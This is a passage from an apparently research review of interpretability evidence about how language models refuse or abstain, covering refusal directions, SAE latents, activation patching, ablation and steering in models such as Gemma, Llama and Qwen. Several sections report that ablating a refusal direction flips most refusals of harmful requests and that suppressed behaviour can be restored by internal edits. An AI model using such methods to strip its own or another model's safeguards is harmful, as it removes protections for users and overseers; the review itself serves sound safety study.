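| Unknown-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B-IT | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B-IT | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B-IT | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 agreement features | Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

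Llama abstained on 120 of 400 questions about known entities and 299 of 400 about unknown ones, a contrast of 179. Installing the direction's "unknown" value in the known-entity questions raised the count from 120 to 280, which is 0.89 of the contrast (160/179). Removing it from the unknown-entity questions lowered the count only from 299 to 287, which is 0.07 of the contrast (12/179).

Llama's result partly resembles the invented model in which either feature is enough, and Gemma's resembles the one that needs both. If the direction were one of several sufficient triggers in Llama, restoring it should undo nearly all of the damage from an early edit. But the early edit lowered abstention from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction raised it only to 262, a rescue fraction of 13/50 = 0.26. Most of the early edit's effect must have reached the output by other routes or otherwise survived the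 repair. The two-feature examples explain how installation and removal can disagree, but they are too simple to describe what happens in Llama.

Two features with the same label can also behave differently. In Gemma, the direction and the unknown-entity latent are both supposed to represent unfamiliarity, and Che and Li tested them at the same layer and token. Removing the direction eliminated 0.61 of the contrast, while removing the latent eliminated 0.07. A claim such as "the model abstains because it represents the entity as unknown" could therefore be true of only one of them.

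The positive case concerns subject-verb agreement. Marks and colleagues (2025) had labelled SAE features in Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters, that help it choose between "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Che and Li tested 147 of these features, spread over six sites, as a single set, using 232 pairs of phrases with nouns that did not appear in the original data. Installation and removal each accounted for about 0.95 of the contrast, and rescue for 0.88. Random sets of features, matched for size and activation frequency, had less than a tenth of the effect.

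Explanations can score high on these tests, so a low score is informative. However, the explanation that succeeded used 147 features in a tiny model, and it covered a behaviour for which one can write nearly perfect minimal pairs. It shows that feature-level explanations can meet the standard, but it is little evidence of whether a single direction for refusal in a large model would.

How values are written into the model also affects the scores. The figures of about 0.95 come from adding each feature's own direction to the residual stream. When the SAE encodes the edited stream, it doesn't return exactly the target values, partly because the directions overlap. Che and Li also searched for an edit that makes the SAE return the target values almost exactly. With that edit, the removal score hardly changed, at 0.98, but installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. Their explanation is that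 later layers use the residual stream, not the SAE's encoding of it, so an edit can match the target values more closely yet be less like the natural computation. A strength score therefore applies to a feature only for a particular site, set of tokens and method of writing the value.

### What the refusal control shows

Che and Li included a refusal direction as a positive control, to check that an edit within the natural range can change behaviour at all. They used Gemma 2 2B-IT again and computed the direction as Arditi and colleagues did, but from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they instructed the model to answer or to refuse. They edited layer 15 at the last token of the prompt and tested 100 held-out prompts.

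| Edit | Where | Change in refusal (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set strength to its average on "refuse" prompts | One layer and token | +29 | 18 to 39 |
| Set strength to its average on "answer" prompts | One layer and token | −6 | −11 to −2 |
| Set strength to zero | One layer and token | −5 | −10 to −1 |
| Directional ablation | All layers and tokens | −45 | −55 to −35 |

The 29-point increase strengthens the case that the refusal direction causes refusal. An ordinary value at one token was enough to make the model refuse substantially more often, so the effect doesn't require an intervention as strong as adding the direction at every token. The unknown-entity latent failed a similar test.

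Che and Li report no natural contrast for these prompts, so we can't tell how close this comes to full sufficiency. The direction would account for nearly all of the effect of the instruction to refuse if that instruction normally adds 30 points to the refusal rate, but about a third if it adds 90.

The difference between −6 and −45 has at least two possible explanations. The model may carry the same information at other tokens and layers, so that deleting it in one place leaves the other copies intact, while ablating the direction everywhere deletes them all. Alternatively, ablating the direction everywhere may disrupt more than the refusal signal, since it constrains the model's activations throughout the prompt and the reply. The single-site results are consistent with both explanations. Tests at intermediate scales, such as removing the direction at all the template tokens in one layer,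 would help distinguish them.

The larger limitation is that Che and Li's control tests only refusal on instruction. A prompt that tells the model to refuse need not contain anything harmful, so this direction may represent an instruction to decline rather than a judgement about the request. Refusing on instruction and refusing harmful requests could use different mechanisms, which would also fit the weaker effect of ablation on the Llama-2 models under their default system prompt. The control therefore supports the claim that a refusal direction can work at natural values, in one small model and for refusal on instruction. It doesn't test whether the harmful–harmless direction explains why models refuse harmful requests.

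The refusal scores also come from a small judge model, Qwen2.5-3B. For the main abstention experiments, Che and Li used a stronger judge, which had a balanced accuracy of 0.94 when checked against two human annotators on 574 replies.

### Causal abstraction

Installation and removal are instances of a more general test, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses to define when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a neural network. The researcher proposes an algorithm with a few variables and matches each variable to part of the network. The algorithm is faithful if intervening on its variables has the same effects as intervening on the matching parts of the network.

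Their main tool is the interchange intervention, another name for activation patching, which copies activations from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Their worked example uses four shapes arranged in two pairs. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "false" otherwise. The proposed algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the two results. In the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), the left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the answer is "false". In the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the left pair does not match. If the algorithm runs on the base input but uses the source's result for the left pair, neither pair counts as matching, and the answer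 becomes "true". If the network follows this algorithm, copying the source activations of the neurons assigned to the left-pair variable into the base run should also change the network's answer to "true".

In these terms, the claim that a direction mediates refusal describes a chain of three variables:

request → strength of the direction → refusal

If the request affects refusal only through the direction, then copying the direction's strength from a harmful request into a harmless one must transfer all of the difference in refusal (an installation fraction of 1), and copying it the other way must eliminate all of it (a removal fraction of 1). A fraction below 1 measures how far the chain from request to direction to refusal falls short as a description of the model, provided that the edit covers every place where the direction acts. Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction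 for such imperfect descriptions, and the researcher chooses how to score disagreement between the description and the model and which interventions to count.

Accuracy on interchange interventions isn't enough unless there is some limit on how the researcher matches variables to the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the matching can use arbitrarily complicated functions of the activations, any algorithm can be matched to any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. In experiments, they also found the problem in networks that don't solve the task. They reached 100 per cent accuracy with language models whose weights were still random, on a task that requires working out which of two people is receiving something, because the flexible matching function had learned the task itself.

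Most work on refusal avoids this extreme because it uses directions, which are linear. This assumes that models store the relevant information linearly, which seems reasonable so far. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no one had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. A difference in means is also hard to overfit, because the researcher computes it directly instead of searching for the direction that gives the best intervention result.

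Researchers still do some searching when they choose among layers, tokens or thousands of latents, so testing on new inputs is important. Sutter and colleagues' flexible matching had low accuracy on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Che and Li also tested on new nouns.

### Stating the assumptions

Two position papers from 2026 argue that researchers should be more explicit about what their causal claims rest on. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, distinguish validation, which reports what happened after an intervention, from identification, which explains why the result points to one mechanism rather than another. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that patching doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway, and that the score measures the behaviour of interest.

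All three matter for refusal. Che and Li's removal results suggest that a single site doesn't account for every pathway. Keeping a feature within its natural values is meant to avoid activating a dormant pathway, but the edit can still produce an overall state that no prompt would. A score that counts stock phrases may miss refusals worded differently. In Che and Li's steering experiment, the original phrase-matching rule gave an abstention rate of 92 per cent, while their judge gave 79 per cent for the same replies.

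Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy behind it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed. To support this, they examined ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They report the same finding from a further audit of 30 papers, but that evidence is much weaker because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, where such a section could not appear. Their argument doesn't depend on these counts, because an unstated assumption is a problem in any paper whose conclusion needs it.

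Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as their running example. They sort questions by Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which has three levels:

- Association: do certain activations go along with refusal?
- Intervention: does changing them alter the rate of refusal?
- Counterfactual: for this particular prompt, would changing them have altered the reply?

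Evidence for a claim at a lower level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. On this account, inducing refusal by changing activations supports the claim that the edit works under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the edited activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will extend to new ways of getting past refusals.

A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. It attributes this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings. It also lists the paper by Arditi and colleagues among those that describe purely associational evidence in causal language, which seems unfair because that paper is built around interventions. The word "mediated" in the paper's title is more open to criticism, since it suggests that refusal ordinarily passes through the direction.

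Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as very hard to establish, partly because one must specify what else stays fixed. This difficulty seems smaller for a neural network than in medicine or economics, because a researcher can run the same prompt twice, changing one value but nothing computed before it, and see whether the reply changes. Removing a feature does this for each prompt in the test set. It doesn't show what would happen on prompts nobody has run, and for those the main problem is generalisation.

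### Whether any set of tests could be enough

In the shapes example, testing can show whether the explanation is correct, because three shapes in four positions give only 81 inputs. These make 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 of a base with two. Geiger and colleagues provide code that verifies that a network they built by hand agrees with the algorithm in every case. A language model accepts far too many prompts to test them all. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompts used in the experiment, so for any finite set of tests, some explanation could fit every result and still fail on other prompts.

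Testing can still support a statistical claim. If a researcher draws 299 pairs at random and installation works on all of them, the failure rate for pairs from that source is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This bound doesn't apply to pairs from other sources. Someone trying to defeat a model's refusals doesn't choose prompts at random, and may look for those on which the explanation fails.

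Combining different kinds of test narrows the alternatives further, because a rival explanation has to account for all the results together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes strong evidence for a circuit as a pattern in which patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. How many of these tests are enough depends on what the explanation is for.

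A developer who wants an alarm for harmful requests needs a feature that is associated with them across new and varied inputs. The feature may combine several concepts, and the model need not use it at all. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about classification, which requires only that a representation keep the two classes separable. A developer who wants to make a model refuse more often needs to show that editing the feature controls refusal, and to measure what else the edit changes, but again doesn't need to show that the model uses the feature without the edit.

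Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also pass the test and then fail in use. They are responding to a pragmatic view, proposed by Nanda and others, that interpretability should aim at measurable success on well-chosen practical tasks. Their example is classifiers built on SAE latents that stopped working when the inputs changed. A developer could discover such failures in a low-stakes tool by monitoring it, but it would be better to know about them in advance if the tool guards against serious misuse.

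Explaining why a model refuses requires more than either of these uses. The feature should have a high installation fraction and a high removal or rescue fraction for a stated class of requests, measured on inputs not used to find it. A high installation fraction with low removal and rescue, as in Llama, would support the claim that the feature can produce the behaviour, but not that it is the reason for it.

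Showing that a model will refuse every request of some dangerous kind is harder still. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety may call for a perfectly faithful interpretation on some sets of inputs, while a rougher one is enough elsewhere. An average fraction of 0.95 is not enough to show this, because the missing 0.05 could come from a few requests on which the feature plays no role. Testing more pairs would make the average more precise but wouldn't identify those requests. A developer would also need reasons to think that untested requests go through the same mechanism as the tested ones.

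## How a successful intervention can mislead

An edit to a model's activations can greatly change how often it refuses, even on new prompts, and still support a wrong explanation of why it refuses. For example, the edit may put the model into a state that ordinary prompts never produce, or the score may count something other than refusal. Many of the clearest demonstrations of this problem come from simpler behaviours, such as completing a sentence with the right name, where researchers have a better idea of what the model should be doing.

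### States that no prompt produces

A model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited context window accepts a finite number of prompts. At any layer, its unedited activations are therefore a finite set of points in a continuous space. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under fairly mild assumptions, steering moves an activation outside this set with probability one. The result covers difference-in-means directions such as the refusal direction. Someone could construct a steering vector that moves an activation exactly onto that of another prompt, but the two runs would almost certainly diverge at the next token.

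The researchers also tested three open models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using a refusal direction and a direction for a malicious persona, with ten prompts for each. They used an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the prompts from unedited activations but found no match for the steered activations, even at the first token. When the researchers made it pick the nearest token each time, it mostly reconstructed the original prompt, and the model responded to that prompt as usual.

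The theorem concerns only exact matches, so it is less damaging than it may seem. Setting one feature to a natural value and leaving everything else alone would probably fail to produce an exact match too. An explanation depends on whether the model processes the edited state much as it processes some natural one, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Their results do support the narrower warning that even when steering changes a behaviour, there may be no prompt that changes it by the same internal route. When they changed the behaviour of Llama-3.2-1B with longer prompts instead, its activations moved further from the steered ones.

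One possible remedy is to make edits follow the shape of the natural activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tests this with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving an activation in a straight line from one answer to another made the probabilities jump between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes favoured unrelated words. Moving it along a curve fitted to natural activations shifted the probabilities smoothly through the days in order. This curve is easier to check because days of the week have a known order. The equivalent for refusal is less clear, so keeping a feature within its natural range is more practical for now.

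### Dormant pathways

An edit can also work by switching on a part of the model that ordinary inputs leave idle. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a tiny network that copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden units:

hidden = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The first unit has no influence on the output. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is zero on every input, so only the third passes the number to the output. Suppose a researcher patches the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which lies halfway between the first and second units, from a run on 5 into a run on 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works even though the number reached the output through the third unit in both original runs. It works because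 the first unit differed between the runs, and the patch turned this difference into activity in the second.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They gave the model sentences that introduce two people and say that one gave something to the other, and the model had to fill in the recipient's name at the end. They optimised a direction in one MLP layer so that patching it would make the model favour the wrong name.

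Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in logits, by 46.7 per cent. Patching the whole layer, which contains the direction, increased the preference by 8 per cent. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, patching reduced the preference by only 13.5 per cent. MLP layers have many dimensions that cannot affect their output. This one has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on its output.

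Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that dropping the inert part is too strict a test. In the toy network, the third unit also fails it, though Makelov and colleagues regard that unit as sound. Dropping the inert part leaves only 20 per cent of the unit's effect, so patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8. Wu and colleagues deny that the phenomenon is an illusion and attribute it to how networks spread information across units.

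The claim about the toy network seems right, so a drop on this test doesn't prove that there is a dormant pathway. The comparison with the whole layer is harder to dismiss. Perhaps the layer contains two signals that normally cancel out, and the direction captures only one. That would be a fact about the model, but the direction still wouldn't explain the model's ordinary answers.

Refusal directions are less exposed to this problem. They usually lie in the residual stream, and the effect of a residual-stream direction for the name task fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent on the same test, where anything over 100 means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. A dormant direction also cancels when researchers subtract the mean for one set of prompts from the mean for the other, because it has about the same value on both. The risk is greater for directions that researchers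 find by optimising for an effect.

### Parts that compensate

Removal can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making an important part look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. Often a later attention layer took over some of the disabled layer's work. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

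In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found such self-repair on ordinary text across several model families and sizes. Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but disabling the head lowers the score by only 0.2. The remaining 0.3 is self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

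Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 per cent of this to normalisation rather than backup components. Normalisation rescales the residual stream before the model computes its output. Disabling a head tends to shorten the stream's vector, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left.

McGrath and colleagues deal with the problem by measuring two effects. The total effect of disabling a part includes the reactions of later parts. To measure the direct effect, they hold every other part at its original value. A direct effect much larger than the total effect is a sign of compensation. This comparison is less useful for a refusal feature in the middle layers, because such a feature acts mostly through later layers, which the direct effect leaves out.

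Layers also counteract one another in unedited models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven open model families, each layer's contribution partly opposed the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite). When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

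Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this correction may be why effective steering often needs extreme values. Even if they are right, a latent that works only at such values wouldn't explain ordinary behaviour, because the correction also happens in ordinary runs.

Refusal may have backup mechanisms of its own. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, identified groups of SAE latents that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B need in order to refuse particular harmful requests. Some of these latents (1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama) were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed necessary. The researchers conclude that these latents stay inactive until others are suppressed, then help restore the refusal. Increasing their activation in Gemma made the model describe meditation as potentially harmful and, at higher values, refuse to discuss it.

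The evidence for backups is weaker in Llama, where 74 per cent of the dormant latents switched on at system tokens, nearly all of them at the beginning-of-text token. A transformer processes that token without any information about what follows, so a latent that switches on there can't be detecting harm in the request. The edit may instead have disturbed the token's usual state, which can affect the processing of every later token.

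Whichever explanation is right, latents that are inactive on a prompt can still matter once a researcher starts editing.

### Behaviour that returns while the latents stay suppressed

Suppressing a set of latents can stop a behaviour without removing the model's capacity for it. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) distinguishes a causal handle, which changes the behaviour when edited, from a complete bottleneck, without which the behaviour can't occur.

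One of their tests used the name task in GPT-2 Small. On 37 prompts, suppressing latents that promote the right name made the model rank the wrong name above it. The researchers then looked for an additional change to the residual stream that would restore the right name while the latents stayed suppressed, and found one for every prompt.

The paper reports similar recoveries in other tasks, including one in which the original edit had made a model refuse. In that task, the recovery depended mainly on the SAE's reconstruction error, and other latents contributed little. Someone monitoring every latent in the dictionary could have missed most of what caused the recovery.

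This is good evidence against any claim that a set of latents is the only route to a behaviour. It is weaker evidence about which routes the model uses without intervention, since an optimised change may create a new route, as in the toy network. Such changes might even produce names that the model would never otherwise output. If that took a change of the same size, the recoveries would be weak evidence of what the original edit had left behind.

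The recoveries also required access to the model's internals. If people can only prompt a model, restoring a behaviour through an internal change doesn't show that a prompt could restore it. Cui and colleagues still consider latents useful for diagnosis and local edits, but they object to treating a successful suppression as proof that the behaviour has gone.

### Words instead of concepts

A feature can distinguish two kinds of text for a trivial reason. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined latents that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Other researchers had taken such latents to represent reasoning, but the latents could instead be responding to words characteristic of reasoning text, such as "wait" and "therefore".

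The researchers studied 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and selected the 100 latents with the largest difference in each. They then took text without reasoning and inserted a few of the tokens that activated each latent most strongly. This activated between 45 and 90 per cent of the latents, depending on the combination. For the rest, they had a language model write counterexamples, which were either text without reasoning that activated the latent or paraphrased reasoning that didn't. No latent met all their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

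The way SAEs work may be partly responsible. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along a direction for one recurring word. Reasoning takes many forms, so suppose it is spread over 100 other directions, with a component of 0.3 along each. The two parts are equally large, because √(100 × 0.3²) = 3. If the dictionary's directions are all at right angles and the sparsity penalty λ is 1, the best sparse code subtracts 0.5 from each component and sets anything smaller to zero. The code therefore contains a value of 2.5 for the word and none of the reasoning. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this, though they present it as motivation for their tests and not as a full account of how SAEs train.

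Latents that researchers select by contrasting harmful and harmless requests could have the same flaw. One could check by putting alarming words into harmless requests and rewriting harmful requests in neutral language. But a latent that responds to alarming words might still be the correct explanation if the model refuses because of those words.

A direction can also be too close to the output. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied models that decline factual questions they can't answer. The main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, an open Alibaba model, and 30 questions it had answered wrongly. Kazei pushed the activation along a refusal direction once, after the last layer, at the last token of the prompt.

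When the steering vector added to the activation was 0.9 times as long as the activation, 97 per cent of replies started with a typical refusal opening, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". A judge model that read the full replies classed only 30 per cent as refusals, because the others went on to answer the question. Doubling the vector's length raised the share of replies with refusal openings to 100 per cent, but the share classed as refusals stayed at 30 per cent.

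Kazei then made the model start with one of these openings without editing its activations. About a third of the replies became refusals, about as many as with the push. So the direction seems to work by changing the first word, after which the model continues the text as it normally would. However, 30 questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the two methods.

Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers to avoid such directions, and they edited every token, so the finding may not apply to their refusal direction. Kazei also didn't test whether refusing unanswerable questions and refusing harmful ones share a direction. But the finding does show that the first word can be a misleading measure of refusal.

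### What the score counts

The choice of measure changed the result considerably in several of these experiments.

| Experiment | Lenient measure | Stricter measure |
|---|---|---|
| Kazei: push towards refusal in Qwen3-1.7B | 97% of replies open like a refusal | 30% are refusals |
| Cui and colleagues: return of non-refusing answers | 23 of 24 don't open like a refusal | 15 of 24 resemble the original answer |
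| Makelov and colleagues: MLP direction in GPT-2 Small | 46.7% of the preference removed | 4.2% of answers changed |

The lenient measures are useful. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components often share a signal, so one that consistently shifts the logits can matter even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. Wu and colleagues reply that a figure as low as 4.2 per cent means the method failed to find anything relevant. Both positions are reasonable, because a logit shift can show that a component contributes to a decision but not that it explains the decision.

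The known weaknesses of phrase matching also affected these experiments. Cui and colleagues discarded one set of latents after finding that its only two usable test cases were mostly repeated punctuation, which their phrase detector had classified as ordinary answers. Prakash and colleagues replaced phrase matching with a classifier that detects harmful answers.

Judge models need checking as well. Kazei used Qwen3-1.7B to label its own replies as correct, wrong or a refusal. Claude gave the same labels on a sample of 30, and a Gemini-based system with web search agreed substantially across all 784, though it was stricter. Even with three labels, there is no category for a safe completion.

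### Different explanations, same results

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out its rivals. The toy network shows how hard this can be. Take any direction (a, b, c) of length one. Patching along it from a run on x′ into a run on x changes the output by

(x′ − x)(a + c)(2b + c)

A patch along (a, b, c) succeeds completely whenever (a + c)(2b + c) = 1. The third unit, (0, 0, 1), and the supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, both satisfy this, as do infinitely many other directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer would make the illusory direction take the role of the third unit, so calling one of them the real carrier is somewhat arbitrary in this network. They argue that real models are different because the rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. Wu and colleagues think both descriptions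 of the toy network's computation are correct.

Kazei's three refusal directions came from a classifier that separates refusals from wrong answers, an SAE latent, and direct optimisation for refusal openings. They lay between 50 and 81 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean no overlap, yet pushing along any of them had nearly the same effects on the replies. Someone who tested only one might have concluded that it was the only refusal direction.

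The three directions are not interchangeable for every purpose. The latent changed the first word with about half the push that the classifier's direction needed, but it was also active on 49 per cent of the wrong answers, so its presence is a poor sign of refusal. The classifier's direction was better at distinguishing the two kinds of reply. The fact that several directions can change the opening word may not matter for controlling that word, but it matters for an explanation, because "the model is about to write 'As'" and "the model has recognised that it doesn't know" lead to different predictions about other prompts.

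### Controls

Pushing a model's activations the same distance in random directions helps to show whether an intervention works because of its direction or its size. In Qwen3-1.7B, random pushes made no difference when they were no longer than the activation itself. With longer pushes, one random direction stopped some of the model's refusals. In Gemma 2 2B, pushes of moderate length along the refusal direction turned 30 to 40 per cent of wrong answers into refusals, and random ones turned 3 to 20 per cent, so size may account for part of the effect.

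Prakash and colleagues ran a similar check with latents. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen active latents changed the outcome on no prompts in Llama and on five in Gemma. But such a control is fairly easy to pass, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions hardly overlaps with anything the model uses. A direction for another real property, such as the topic of the request, would be a stricter control.

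Held-out prompts are a better test if they come from a different source than the prompts used to choose the feature. Kazei picked the SAE latent before steering with it, but the test questions came from the same pool used to pick it. Prompts written to disprove the explanation, like the counterexamples to the reasoning latents, would be an even better test.

Researchers should also compare the size of the edit with the feature's natural values. Kazei's latent averaged 268 on real refusals. On the wrongly answered questions, a push of 200 along its direction left the chance that a response would open with a refusal near zero, and a push of 750 made it near certain. If the direction has length one, as is usual, these numbers are on the same scale, and the full effect took a push nearly three times the latent's average on real refusals.

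Finally, researchers should score complete answers and compare those from the edited model with those the unedited model gives when its reply is started with the same opening words. If the answers match, the feature explains little beyond the opening. But Kazei's three directions would pass or fail most of these controls together. To choose between them, researchers need prompts on which the competing explanations predict different answers.

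## Whether one description covers different requests, wordings and languages

Most experiments so far used undisguised harmful requests in English. Models also decline requests for other reasons, such as a missing attachment, and people can disguise a harmful request or write it in another language. A feature that explains refusal in general should account for these cases too.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

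In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories of request. They used 32 requests from the category and 32 harmless ones to compute each direction. Seven of the categories concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four contain requests that a model can't properly fulfil because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities it lacks, or treat the model as a person. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

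In Gemma, directions computed from different samples of the same category were nearly the same, with average cosine similarities above 0.95 (1 means the same direction). The similarity between categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It was 0.92 between hate speech and help with crimes, but only 0.42 between hate speech and incomplete requests.

The middling values are hard to interpret because ten of the 11 categories drew their harmless requests from the same pool. Suppose the average activations for two categories and for the harmless pool are vectors a, b and c, all of length one and at right angles to each other. The two refusal directions are a − c and b − c, and their cosine similarity is

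(a − c) · (b − c) / (√2 × √2) = 1/2

So two unrelated categories could have a similarity of 0.5 just because they share a comparison set. A shared comparison set explains a similarity of 0.92 less well.

Although the directions differed, steering along them had similar effects. Joad and colleagues tested 200 prompts, half of them harmful. At the highest steering strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 98 per cent of the harmful prompts and 88 per cent of the harmless ones. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since any intervention that makes a model refuse nearly everything would give the same result.

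At a moderate strength, the directions differed more in their effects. Gemma refused 91 to 99 per cent of harmful prompts, depending on the direction, and 38 to 82 per cent of harmless ones. Much of this gap arises because some directions need a higher strength than others to produce the same effect. Five directions, from both groups of categories, each produced an over-refusal rate of 65 to 69 per cent at one of the published strengths. At those strengths, Gemma refused 95 to 100 per cent of harmful prompts. This supports the paper's claim that the directions share one trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, though rates so close to 100 per cent leave little room for differences.

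Steering along the directions changed the reasons the models gave for refusing. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, all its refusals cited its limits as an AI. With the direction for requests for help with crimes, 88 per cent cited safety or ethics. The effect was weaker in Llama, where the first direction also produced safety refusals most often.

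Since the categories also differ in topic, the researchers rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, then computed new directions from them. Steering Gemma along one of these directions raised its refusals citing its limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewrites had no such effect, and the remaining three added only four to seven refusals of the intended kind. The researchers compared these results with the unsteered model but not with steering along the original directions, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the rewriting.

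Joad and colleagues use SAE latents to explain the shared control. For each category, they listed the 1,000 latents in a layer of Gemma whose activity best separated refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. They describe a core of latents common to all 11 lists and a tail specific to a style or topic, such as requests to transcribe audio.

The size of the core, meaning the latents that appear in all 11 lists, is uncertain. One version of the paper gives 878 at layer 9, but this is impossible because the paper's pairwise comparison shows two categories sharing only 787 there. Another version gives 591, which is consistent with the pairwise figures. The overlap is large in any case, but a shared latent doesn't necessarily have one meaning. When the model that labelled the latents was shown examples from all the datasets, it described one latent as responding to missing or external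 content. When it was shown only requests for help with crimes, it described the same latent as responding to malware and doxxing.

### Which directions stop refusals

Ablating a direction is a better test of whether refusals depend on it than steering strongly with it. Joad and colleagues removed each direction and measured how many refusals turned into other replies, using new requests from all 11 categories. They report in their summary that removing a direction built from mixed categories flipped 87 per cent of refusals in Qwen, 70 per cent in Llama and 81 per cent in Gemma, while removing a single-category direction usually flipped far fewer.

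The results in the appendix don't match that description. The figure for Qwen comes from a direction built using harmful requests from only one dataset, WildGuardMix. The other two come from the best of five samples of short questions that the model had refused tersely. Directions built from equal numbers of requests from every category did much worse on average.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
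|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Unsafe requests from XSTest | 91.8% | 39.8% | 1.3% |
| WildGuardMix category | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| WildGuardMix, chosen by the dataset's refusal labels | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| Equal mix of categories, average of five samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Short questions refused tersely, best of five samples | 63.4% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

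Mixing categories therefore does not explain what makes a direction effective. The two WildGuardMix directions each used 32 harmful requests from the same dataset, yet one flipped 1.8 per cent of Gemma's refusals and the other 75.8 per cent. The researchers selected the requests differently for each direction, but it is unclear why this mattered so much.

A weak result for a category's direction also doesn't show that the category has its own mechanism. In Gemma, none of the directions for the four non-safety categories flipped more than 5 per cent of the refusals in that group. If the model had relied on each direction to refuse such requests, removing it should have flipped more of them. The Llama figures warrant extra caution because the test requests were ones that a Qwen model had refused, so Llama may have answered some of them without any edit.

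The main text also says that removing "the safety direction" nearly eliminates safety refusals, which seems to contradict the low figures for most safety categories. The claim rests on a separate test, in which Gemma still refused 0 to 15 per cent of requests in the seven safety categories and 34 to 45 per cent in the other four. The paper doesn't identify the direction. It is very unlikely to be the WildGuardMix direction, which flipped only 2.5 per cent of Gemma's safety refusals in the larger comparison.

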